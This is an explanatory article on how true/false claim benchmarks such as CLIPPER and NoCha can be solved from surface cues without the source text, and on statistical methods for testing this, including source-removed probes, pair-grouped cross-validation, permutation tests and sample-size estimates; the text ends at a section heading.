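# Can true/false claim benchmarks be solved from surface cues alone, and how can one test for it?

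## What does it mean to solve a true/false benchmark without reading the source?

A true/false claim benchmark tests whether a system can judge if a statement is correct, usually by checking it against a source such as a novel, a news article or a passage of evidence. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well language models verify statements, and some also use them as training data. Both uses assume that nobody can tell the true statements from the false ones without the source.

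*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) introduces a dataset of 19,000 model-written claims about public-domain novels. In one pair of claims, the crew of a spaceship called the Polaris, originally sent to test an audio transmitter on Tara, explores the planet's surface. The two claims differ only in how the crew does this. In one it uses a jet boat without landing, and in the other it lands the spaceship. One claim is true and the other is false, and it is not obvious how anyone could tell which is which without reading the novel.

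One guesser might think that "without landing" is an oddly specific detail, more likely copied from a book than invented, and pick the jet boat. Another might think that crews who explore planets normally land on them, and pick the spaceship. The jet boat version is true, so the first guesser got the right answer without verifying anything. If the same hunch works on enough other pairs, that person will do well on a reading test without reading the source.

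### Claims, cues and shortcuts

Here, a claim is a statement that a benchmark labels true or false, and its source is the text a reader should need to determine that label. A true claim and a false claim that differ in one detail, like the two about the Polaris, form a minimal pair.

A surface cue is a feature of wording or format that a program can measure without checking whether the claim is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) uses six: the number of negation words, whether the text opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. The true Polaris claim has 23 words, including the negation "without", and the false one has 21 words and no negation, but a single pair can't show whether these cues predict truth in general.

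A surface cue that correlates with the label because of how people or models made the dataset is an artefact. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to the patterns that crowd workers leave in sentences when they all follow the same writing instructions. Artefacts are specific to a dataset, and the same cue can indicate opposite labels in two datasets. For example, Gururangan and colleagues found that words such as "nobody" and "never" mark statements that contradict their source, whereas Namjoo and colleagues point out that the right answer is often a denial in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions.

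A shortcut is a way to get the right label without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, add the criterion that a shortcut works on data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by position and ignore their appearance.

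The new pictures in that experiment had the same flaw as the old ones, so testing on them could not reveal it. Most benchmarks have the same weakness. If the training and test claims were produced by the same procedure, an artefact in the training claims will normally appear in the test claims too, so a good score on held-out items is weak evidence of which rule a model has learned.

### Chance level and AUC

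The chance level is the score a system would get with no information about individual items. It is 50% for single claims when half of them are true. Pham and colleagues give credit only when a model labels both claims in a pair correctly, so independent coin flips earn 25%, and a system that labels every claim "true" earns zero even though half its answers are right. In an unbalanced dataset, the relevant baseline is the share of the most common label. For example, a system that labels every claim "true" scores 80% when 80% of the claims are true.

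This dependence on the mix of labels is one reason to use another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Google's machine-learning tutorial *Classification* explains the AUC as the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive item (here, a true claim) above a randomly chosen negative one (a false claim). An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

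Suppose that three true claims have 23, 19 and 16 words, and three false ones have 21, 15 and 14. A classifier ignores what the claims mean and scores each one by its word count. The 23-word claim scores higher than all three false claims, and the 19-word and 16-word claims each score higher than two. The true claim therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false claim, which gives an AUC of about 0.78.

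Accuracy on the same six claims depends on where one draws the line. Calling everything above 17 words true gets four of six right. A line between 15 and 16 words gets five right, and a line at 30 words calls every claim false and gets three. The AUC is 0.78 throughout, because it depends only on the ranking. An AUC well below 0.5 is informative too: the classifier has found a real difference and has it backwards, so reversing its answers would put it above chance. (Six claims are of course far too few to show that any such difference is real.)

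### Three routes to the right answer

Without seeing the source, a model can beat chance by using the claim's surface form, drawing on prior knowledge, or judging which version of the claim is more plausible. Only surface form is a formatting cue. People often treat the three as one, but a dataset builder has to respond to each differently.

**Surface form** cues can be detected by counting words, without understanding the sentence. A classifier with a handful of features can exploit them if the artefact is strong enough.

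**Prior knowledge** means that the model already learned the relevant fact, sometimes a general one, in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an ability worth having. It evaluates 18 methods on nine datasets for estimating the probability that a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" is true, using only what the model has stored. What counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the benchmark is for. Recall is what that evaluation is meant to measure, but it undermines a test of whether a model can check a claim against a document.

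Sometimes a model has learned about the source itself in training. The ship and the transmitter in the Polaris claim match those in *Danger in Deep Space*, a science-fiction novel from the early 1950s that is free on Project Gutenberg, and a model trained on that copy might retain some of the plot. How much of a book a model retains varies enormously. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, counting the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost in full. A true/false question requires much less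 than word-for-word recall, since a model whose training data included only a plot summary might answer correctly.

A recent experiment suggests that withholding the source is what leads a model to answer from memory. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people who happened to have famous names, and asked for each person's occupation, age and country according to the text. When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, no model gave the remembered answer. When the text didn't mention the attribute, one of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for invented names, even though it could have answered "cannot determine". Of the labels it gave without support from the text, 98.6% were correct about the celebrity.

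An older result fits the same pattern. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that models given a statement and a randomly chosen passage were more likely to answer that the passage implied the statement when they also judged the statement to be already attested. A random passage usually contains no evidence about the statement, so this too is a case of missing evidence. Neither result shows that a model given the right book will ignore it, since a model might score well from memory without the source and still rely on the source when it has one.

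A reader can judge **plausibility** without knowing the particular book, by using a sense of how things usually go. Language models have something like this sense. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied sentences about events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). They paired sentences from two categories, subtracted the model's internal representation of one from that of the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction inside the model. In models with at least two billion parameters, that direction sorted new pairs at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence.

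Benchmark claims rarely offer such easy contrasts. Both Polaris versions are possible in a space adventure, and Pham and colleagues instructed the claim-writing model to make the false version sound plausible. A model would then have to distinguish likely events from somewhat less likely ones, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports a weaker link between plausibility and sentence probability for such events than for possible and impossible ones. Plausibility can also mislead, since landing is the more ordinary way to explore a planet but is the false answer here. Pham and colleagues print the pair as an example of the changes that led a model to accept a false claim, even though that model had the whole book to consult. Plausibility can raise a score only if the true claims are fairly consistently more ordinary than the false ones across the dataset, or fairly consistently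 less ordinary.

The routes overlap. *Event knowledge in large language models* also finds that the probability a model gives a sentence depends on both its plausibility and its surface properties, so a high score from a language model doesn't by itself show which one produced it. The routes still need different remedies. Balancing the wording of true and false claims doesn't stop a model from using a novel it has memorised, and claims about an unpublished novel can still have word counts that give away the answer.

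### Where the problem first showed up

The best-known demonstrations come from natural language inference, a task in which a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. Most datasets use three labels: entailment (the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) and neutral (it might be either).

Claim verification has the same structure, with the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. A true claim is one that the source entails, and a false claim is usually one that it contradicts. The main difference is the length of the premise, which is a sentence in a typical inference dataset but averages about 90,000 tokens for the novels in CLIPPER. A cue in the claim therefore lets a model skip much more reading.

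In 2018 two groups independently tested whether classifiers could label hypotheses without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and two-word sequences, on hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of photo captions paired with hypotheses written by crowd workers, it labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which draws its premises from a wider range of genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

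In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural classifier on ten datasets, giving it only the hypothesis. It clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset about the properties of people and things in a sentence, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used the premise.

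That last figure is less damning than it looks, because many of the hypotheses in that dataset had the form "X was sentient", and the classifier could label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false from the meaning of the nouns. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such background knowledge from statistical irregularities in the data. They regard using it as a legitimate part of understanding language, but also as a sign that the item doesn't test inference. They also cite an older definition, under which a premise *p* entails a hypothesis *h* only if *p* raises the probability that *h* is true, so P(*h* | *p*) must exceed P(*h*). "Paris is the capital of France" makes a poor test item because P(*h*) is close to 1 before anyone opens the source.

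The results on the four datasets where the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label need similar care. One dataset has premises like "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and its hypotheses replace "they" with either "dogs" or "people". A human can pick the sensible version without the premise, so the 2018 classifier's score of 49.95% reflects its own limits more than a lack of cues in the dataset. Later work, including *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), found that inference data written by language models also contains cues to the label that don't depend on the premise.

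### What a contaminated score is worth

If a model can get the label from the claim alone, a high score is not good evidence that it verified anything. Gururangan and colleagues estimated how much this mattered for the systems of their day. They split the SNLI test set into items their premise-free classifier had labelled correctly ("easy") and items it had got wrong ("hard"), then tested three leading models with the premises supplied. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, so the overall score considerably overstated its ability. But 72.7% is still far above guessing, and a model that relied only on the same cues would have done badly on the hard items, so these systems were using the premise for something.

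Training on a dataset with an artefact is a worse problem, because the model can learn the artefact. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) warns that a model that has learned to rely on the hypothesis may do poorly on other datasets, whose artefacts differ. Namjoo and colleagues add that developers may not notice, because training on the benchmark raises the score without improving the capability being tested.

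The same pipeline produced CLIPPER's training and test claims, so a model trained on it could learn surface cues that also work on the test. After Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the training claims, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 27.9% to 76.0%. The model may have become much better at checking claims against novels, but it may also have learned patterns in how the claim-writing model phrases falsehoods. The ordinary test score can't distinguish between these explanations, so the obvious next step is to test the model again without the books.

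## How is a source-removed test run, step by step?

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the test into four steps. The first is to choose which part of the input to keep. The next three are to cut every training and test item down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and score it on the reduced test items. For a claim benchmark, that means deleting the novel or article and keeping only the claim and its label. If the new model beats chance on claims it wasn't trained on, the claims contain cues that predict their labels. Poliak and colleagues wanted dataset builders to report a baseline like this with every new inference dataset.

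The test must be run on a new model, trained without the sources. A model trained with sources may do badly on blank ones just because it never saw any in training, so a low score would be weak evidence that the claims lack surface cues.

The author also has to choose the probe's format. A probe (a classifier used only to test whether a text contains some information) can label one claim at a time or pick the true claim from a pair. Picking is easier because whatever the two claims share cancels out. If the aim is to find out how well a model could score on the benchmark by cheating, the probe should use the benchmark's format.

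Probes range from a word counter to a fine-tuned language model. It makes sense to start with the simplest, because when a word counter succeeds, the author knows exactly which cue it used, whereas a large model's success could have several causes.

### Probes that count words

The weakest probe scores each claim by a single number, such as its length. The only training it needs is to find out whether longer claims tend to be true or false. Even this can be enough to tell true claims from false ones. *HaluBench* is a benchmark for detecting unsupported answers, and about two thirds of its 14,900 items come from HaluEval, an older dataset in which the faithful answers are mostly short names and the hallucinated ones long sentences. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that answer length alone has an AUC of 0.970 on the 10,000 HaluEval items and 0.720 on the full set. Mixing in other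 data weakened the artefact but didn't remove it, so even this probe is worth running separately on each part of a benchmark.

A null result from a one-feature rule rules out only that feature, and other surface cues could still predict the labels. For example, FEVER-Symmetric is a set of claims about Wikipedia facts whose builders paired most claims with a minimally edited opposite. A negation detector gets an AUC of only 0.543 on it, according to *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026). This is unsurprising because only 22 of the 316 claims contain an explicit negation word.

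The next simplest method is a logistic regression on a few named features, such as the six that Namjoo and colleagues call SURFACE6. The table shows SURFACE6 applied to an invented answer, "No, the crew probably did not land on the planet".

| Feature | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Negation lead | 1 if the text opens with one of eight phrases, such as "No," or "There is no"; otherwise 0 | 1 |
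| Negation count | Number of words from a list of 14, such as "not", "never" and "can't" | 2 |
| Hedge rate | Hedging expressions, such as "might" or "probably", divided by the number of words | 0.1 |
| Word count | Number of words | 10 |
| Average word length | Letters per word | 3.8 |
| Type–token ratio | Distinct words divided by all words | 0.9 |

The choice of words in the lists affects the counts. "Without" is not among the 14 negations, so the true claim about the Polaris would get a negation count of zero despite containing "without landing". When Namjoo and colleagues added "without" and 12 similar words, the AUC on TruthfulQA barely changed, but a benchmark with a different style could easily be more sensitive to the choice.

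The protocol first standardises each feature: it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that word counts and hedge rates are on the same scale. Logistic regression then estimates the probability that the text is true as

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₆z₆)),

where the z's are the standardised features and the training procedure picks the constant b and the weights w. A positive weight means that more of the feature makes "true" more likely. To avoid scoring the classifier on its own training data, Namjoo and colleagues divide the pairs into five groups, or folds, train on four and score the fifth, and rotate until every answer has a score. Both answers to a question always go in the same fold. On TruthfulQA the resulting AUC is 0.715.

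One can then drop features and refit to see which matter, but it is better to drop related features together. On TruthfulQA, dropping the negation lead alone lowers AUC by 0.001, and dropping the negation count alone lowers it by 0.074. Dropping both lowers it by 0.12, because each feature partly makes up for the loss of the other.

This probe cannot have memorised the book, which is a great advantage. It cannot detect cues outside the six features, or some patterns within them. Each feature can only push the score steadily up or down, so the regression could miss a difference in length if the false claims were either very short or very long and the true ones were in between.

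A bag-of-words classifier removes the need to guess the features. It takes every word in the training claims as a possible cue and ignores the order of the words. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* used a simple version, Naive Bayes, on hypotheses that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral wrote under the instructions once given to SNLI's crowd workers. To find the words responsible, it computed for each word w and label l

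p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

kept the words for which this was at least 0.8, and sorted them by frequency. "Swimming" appears 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, and 92% of the time it marks a contradiction. Sorting by frequency is sensible because a word that gives the label away perfectly but occurs twice can hardly affect the score.

The same work also measured how few words a classifier needs. With only the ten most informative words, the classifiers for all three model-written datasets labelled more than 60% of items correctly, while the one for the human-written original did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

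Word cues can remain after simpler cues, such as length, are filtered out. *FlashAttention with Statistics* used TF–IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, and got an AUC of 0.842 on a split of HaluBench. On a split with length filtering, the AUC fell to 0.663, still well above chance.

A bag of words can't represent word order. "The captain rescued the pilot" and "the pilot rescued the captain" contain the same words, so this probe must give them the same score. It also needs each predictive word to appear often enough to learn from, but in a benchmark of a few hundred claims, most words appear once or twice.

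### Probes that start from a pretrained model

An encoder such as BERT is a network, trained on a large body of text, that turns a text into a list of numbers. Fine-tuning it on claims and labels lets the probe use word order and treat similar words alike, so it usually finds more surface cues. On the human-written SNLI items in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, accuracy without the premise was 64% for Naive Bayes and 72% for BERT. On the model-written versions, BERT reached 86–96%. Reporting the score with the source alongside such figures is useful. Feng and colleagues trained one BERT-based classifier both ways on SNLI and got 70.1% without the premise and 88.3% with it.

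The extra power makes success harder to interpret. An encoder has some knowledge of the world from its earlier training, so it might label a claim correctly because the claim is plausible or well known. Failure is ambiguous too, since the training set may have been too small or the training settings bad. An author can check for this by planting a cue, such as a harmless word added to 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, and seeing whether the probe finds it. If the probe misses a cue of that size, its null result on the real claims is only weak evidence that they lack surface cues.

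A prompted language model needs no training claims. The tester gives it the claim without the book and asks for "true" or "false". The model can use retained facts, the claim's plausibility, and any general tendency for false statements to sound a certain way.

The prompt should not give the model the option to decline. "I can't tell without the book" is a sensible answer, but it makes the score depend on how the experimenter counts refusals. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" avoids this problem and also ranks the claims, which is necessary for computing an AUC.

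In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the ways a prompted model can reach a correct answer on multiple-choice questions. They give three models the answer options without the question, and ask each model to reason step by step, choose an option and then guess the question. If the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one, they flag the item as having a shortcut. If the guess does match, they consider this less of a problem, because the model has in effect answered the intended question.

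Another model judges whether the questions match. The best judge agreed with human labels on 82% of items, while never flagging anything would have agreed on 64%. A similar test for claims could ask the model being tested which book the claim comes from and what happens in the scene. A correct title would suggest that the model answered from memory, although it can recognise a book and still pick its answer for another reason.

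The strongest probe in the series is a language model fine-tuned on only the claims and their labels. It can combine all the cues above with any patterns specific to the dataset.

### Why prompting can't replace training

Training a model on labeled claims can reveal surface cues that prompting misses, because prompting measures only what the model can already do, not what it could learn. A model that has seen no labels can't learn a rule like "in this dataset, the claim with the more specific detail is usually true," so a benchmark might seem free of surface cues when a model is prompted and still turn out to be very easy for a trained one.

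Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, ran both tests on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, giving it the answer options without the question. On MMLU-Pro, an academic knowledge test with ten options per question, the model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning, compared with 10% by chance.

Their result on GoldenSwag is more worrying. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the right ending for a short text. Prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when given only the answer options. But after fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag without the question, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The filtering had left a pattern that a model could learn through training.

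A model can also score well when prompted but gain little from training. That suggests that the model is using knowledge it already has and that the dataset adds few regularities of its own.

### Training on the test set

Many benchmarks consist only of a test set, so there is nothing to train a probe on. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, solve this with k-fold cross-validation, the same rotation that SURFACE6 uses. They designed their method for benchmarks that ask about images and videos. They split the questions into five folds, fine-tune a language model (Qwen2-7B) on the text of four folds without the images, and score it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.

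They would recommend this even when a separate training set exists. A probe trained on separate data finds biases from the process that generated both sets, but it can miss flaws introduced by selecting or filtering the test items.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives the correct option. The average score estimates how much of the benchmark can be solved without the source, and individual scores show the designer which questions to inspect. Brown and colleagues also score the same model before any fine-tuning and subtract that score, to separate what the model learned from the test set from what it could already do. The differences in the table come from unrounded scores.

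| Benchmark | Prompted, no images | Trained on the other folds, no images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench uses templated questions about the layout of rooms in videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2", which a model learns quickly from the other folds but has no reason to guess beforehand. By contrast, training on MMMU, which requires a lot of specialist knowledge, didn't help, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images.

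MMStar illustrates how prompting alone can miss differences between benchmarks. Its blind prompted score of 24.2 is about the same as the 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, and both are close to guessing. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

With the source in place of the image, the procedure for a claim benchmark would go as follows:

1. Delete the source from every item, and keep the claim and its label.
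2. Divide the claims into five folds, with both members of a pair in the same fold. If there are enough books or articles, keep all claims about each one together as well.
3. Prompt a language model to judge every claim, and record the probability of "true" relative to "false".
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the claims and labels of four folds, and record the same probability for the claims in the fifth. Repeat until every claim has a held-out score.
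5. Compute the AUC of the prompted scores and of the fine-tuned scores, and compare them with 0.5 and with each other.

An AUC above 0.5 with prompting alone suggests that the model is using memory, plausibility or common habits of phrasing. A further rise after fine-tuning suggests that it has also learned regularities in the dataset, although fine-tuning can also teach it the answer format or how to make better use of knowledge it already had.

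In the original experiments, the measured gain depended on how badly formatted answers were scored. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers chance credit. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to 18.4. Gains on CV-Bench also ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs, and on MMMU the change was −0.7 by average probability but +5.4 by plain accuracy. An author should therefore fix the scoring rule before looking at the results and run the procedure more than once. Running time is not a great obstacle, since the five rounds took 36 minutes for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench on a single H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

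Even this probe only sets a lower limit. Chandak and colleagues express the point through the total variation distance between the correct and incorrect texts, which is 0 if the two kinds have identical distributions and 1 if no text could belong to both. When half the claims are true, the best possible accuracy for labelling single claims is

½ + ½ × (total variation distance).

A probe whose true accuracy is 60% therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.2. At 50% accuracy the lower bound is 0, which is uninformative because a distance is never negative. A better probe might raise the bound, but no probe run without the source can find a cue that works only in combination with it.

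### Why both claims in a pair belong in one fold

Suppose someone randomly splits a dataset of minimal pairs into five folds without keeping the pairs together. About four in five test claims then have their twin, with the opposite label, in the training data. A classifier that gives each test claim the label of the training claim with the most words in common copies the twin's label and gets these claims wrong. For the remaining fifth, it copies the label of an unrelated claim and is right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

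Real classifiers show the same effect, though they match words less literally. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* used an ungrouped five-fold split on the claims of FEVER-Symmetric, where one claim might give a founding date of 1971 and its twin 1991. BERT represents two such claims by nearly the same numbers. Two simple classifiers trained on those numbers got AUCs of 0.425 and 0.402, significantly below chance. They got 0.357 and 0.332 on the 228 claims with an identifiable twin, and 0.601 and 0.594 on the 88 without one.

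The work's own, more elaborate method scored 0.509 in the run that separated the two groups, and the work treats such a score as the correct result for a dataset without artefacts. However, that figure combines 0.445 on the claims with twins and 0.662 on those without. The 0.662 is imprecise because few claims lack twins, but a bad split can still produce a reassuring score near 0.5 when a real cue raises the AUC and the separated twins lower it.

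FEVER-Symmetric came without a list of its pairs, so they had to be reconstructed from the text.

*Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* matched each claim with the opposite-label claim that shared the most words with it, and accepted the match if the shared words made up at least 60% of all the distinct words in the two claims. This gave 228 paired claims, compared with 292 at a threshold of 40% and 168 at 70%. Builders who still have the pair identifiers should publish them.

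Repeated items can distort test results well beyond language. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) searched standard datasets of time series, such as sensor readings, for test series that also occur in the training data. On one dataset, a classifier got every repeated series right and 68.1% of the others. On another, where some repeated series have conflicting labels, it got none of the repeated series right and 98.6% of the others.

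Leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on everything except a single item, has a related defect. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* gives the simplest example, a dataset with 50 positive and 50 negative items and a classifier that always predicts the most common label in its training data. Removing a positive item leaves the negatives in the majority, so the classifier wrongly predicts "negative". Removing a negative item causes the opposite error, so the accuracy is 0% instead of 50%. Ordinary classifiers are also affected. In simulations with random features and random labels, *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* found an average AUC of 0.23 for logistic regression, where a fair test would give 0.5. Folds made of whole pairs avoid this imbalance because each fold and each training set contains equal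 numbers of true and false claims.

Claims are worth grouping by novel as well as by pair. Claims about the same novel share characters and events, so a model that trains on some of them could learn parts of the plot and apply them to the others. Brown and colleagues had the same problem with questions about the same room. When they kept each room's questions in one fold, the score of their simpler probe, a random forest on hand-made features, fell from 43.0 to 38.8 on VSI-Bench, while the language model's gain from training fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. They advise reporting results both with and without this grouping.

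They also describe a check for probes with features computed from the labels, such as how often a word occurs in true claims. Shuffling the labels in the held-out fold should not change any of that fold's feature values. If it does, the features were computed using the held-out labels.

### Does the score beat chance?

Always predicting the most common label can give a high accuracy, but its AUC is exactly 0.5, as *HalluScan* (2026) notes. For example, SURFACE6 gets an accuracy of 75% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with one right answer in four. Calling every answer wrong would give the same accuracy, and SURFACE6's AUC is only 0.542. Namjoo and colleagues therefore use the AUC as their main measure.

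To find out whether an AUC could be luck, they use a permutation test that respects the pairs. For each pair, one tosses a coin and swaps the "true" and "false" labels if it lands heads. One then repeats the whole cross-validation on the relabelled data and notes the AUC. After many repetitions, the AUCs show what the probe scores when the labels have no connection with the wording. The p-value is

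p = (1 + number of shuffled AUCs at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. Swapping within pairs leaves each pair with one true and one false claim, so the shuffled datasets have the same structure as the real one.

The shuffled scores show how much the AUC varies by chance. For TruthfulQA, with 790 pairs, they averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017. For a set of 277 items from the inference dataset RTE, which had no pairs, the labels were shuffled freely across items. The standard deviation there was 0.046, so an AUC of 0.55 on that set would be unremarkable.

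A binomial test would be simpler, but it treats each held-out answer as an independent coin toss. In cross-validation the answers aren't independent, because the models for the different folds share most of their training data. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on analyzing brain scans, warns that applying the test to cross-validated accuracy yields too many significant results, both above and below chance.

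One needs a confidence interval to judge how large the leak is, because a p-value doesn't measure its size. The interval can be computed with a bootstrap over pairs. One draws as many pairs as the original dataset contains, at random and with replacement, computes the AUC, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single claims instead would treat the two claims in a pair as separate evidence.

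Namjoo and colleagues give intervals of this kind for TruthfulQA and for a selection of 95 of its pairs. The full set has an AUC of 0.715, with an interval from 0.691 to 0.740. The selection has a similar AUC, 0.702, but a wider interval, from 0.625 to 0.776.

Running all six kinds of probe gives six chances of a false alarm. If the probes were independent, at least one would reach p < 0.05 on a clean dataset about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Requiring p < 0.05/6, or roughly 0.008, from each probe keeps the overall risk at 5% or below.

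### How many pairs are enough?

The calculation is easiest when the probe gets both claims in a pair and picks one. With no information, it is right half the time. Over n independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. To have an 80% chance of detecting an edge at the usual 5% level, the true edge has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In percentage points, this gives:

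| Pairs | Standard error | 95% margin | Edge detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 14.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | ±4.9 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 4.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 | 1.4 |

Suppose a probe picks the true claim in 53 of 100 pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 63%, so the dataset could have no artefact, or one that raises accuracy ten points above chance. The same 53% on 1,000 pairs gives an interval from just under 50% to about 56%, which rules out a large artefact but doesn't settle whether there is a small one. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs.

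Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits won't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the limited number of test items and new splits don't add any. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) demonstrates the point with simulated data, for which the best possible classifier is known in advance. That classifier needs no training, so its predictions can't vary from split to split, but its measured accuracy still varied around the true value about as widely as a trained classifier's.

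The table is also optimistic for a benchmark with many claims per book. If the probe does unusually well on one pair from a novel, it may well do so on the others, perhaps because the model remembers the plot. With m pairs per book and a correlation of ρ between the results for pairs from the same book, n pairs are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 pairs from 100 novels and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to 526, and the margin grows from 3.1 points to 4.3. In that situation the bootstrap should draw whole books instead of pairs.

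## Can true and false claims about a book be told apart without the book?

Pham and colleagues ran two tests on CLIPPER with the novels removed and concluded that its true and false claims are hard to tell apart without them. Whether the results support this depends on how they produced the claims and on what score guessing would get when a pair counts only if both its claims are judged correctly. They took the task and the scoring rule from NoCha, an earlier benchmark whose claims came mostly from people who had read the books.

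### NoCha: pairs from readers

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha to test whether language models can reason over an entire novel. It has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens. Apart from four classics, the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so that models would have had little chance to learn about them in training.

The annotators, 18 freelancers and five volunteers, named recent books they had already read. For each pair, they wrote a true claim about an event or character, then a false one about the same thing. Their guidelines were to keep some truth in the false claim and to avoid swapping in random names, which makes a falsehood too easy to spot.

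NoCha's website gives an example from a fantasy novel. In the true claim, a character, Nusis, is unable to work out what kind of portal a key opens, despite her skills. In the false claim, she uses her skills and succeeds. The claims are 26 and 27 words long and differ in two places, with "despite" changed to "by using" and "unable" to "able". If readers tended to put setbacks in their true claims and successes in their false ones, a classifier could learn that pattern, but one pair isn't enough to tell whether they did.

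In about 30% of the pairs, a language model wrote one of the two claims, which is a more specific reason to suspect a cue. Karpinska and colleagues trained their annotators by giving them a model's false claim and asking them to write a true counterpart, and kept the pairs that passed quality control. The false claims in these pairs are therefore in a model's style and the true ones in a person's, although the team edited some of the model's claims. A classifier that recognises model-written text might do better than chance without knowing anything about the plot.

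Karpinska and colleagues report no score for models that see only the claims, so the size of any such leak is unknown. Outsiders can't easily measure it either, because the team keeps most of the dataset private. They do this because of copyright and to keep developers from training on it. The public sample has 63 pairs about the four classics. If a probe tried to pick the true claim from each pair, its measured accuracy would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points.

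They do discuss a related test, in which a model answers questions without the text to show that it hasn't memorised it. They think failing this test proves little, because a model might not remember enough of a novel to answer unaided but still benefit from the memory once it has the text. Their solution is to keep adding new novels, which is a good answer to memorisation but doesn't address cues in the wording.

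### CLIPPER: pairs from a model

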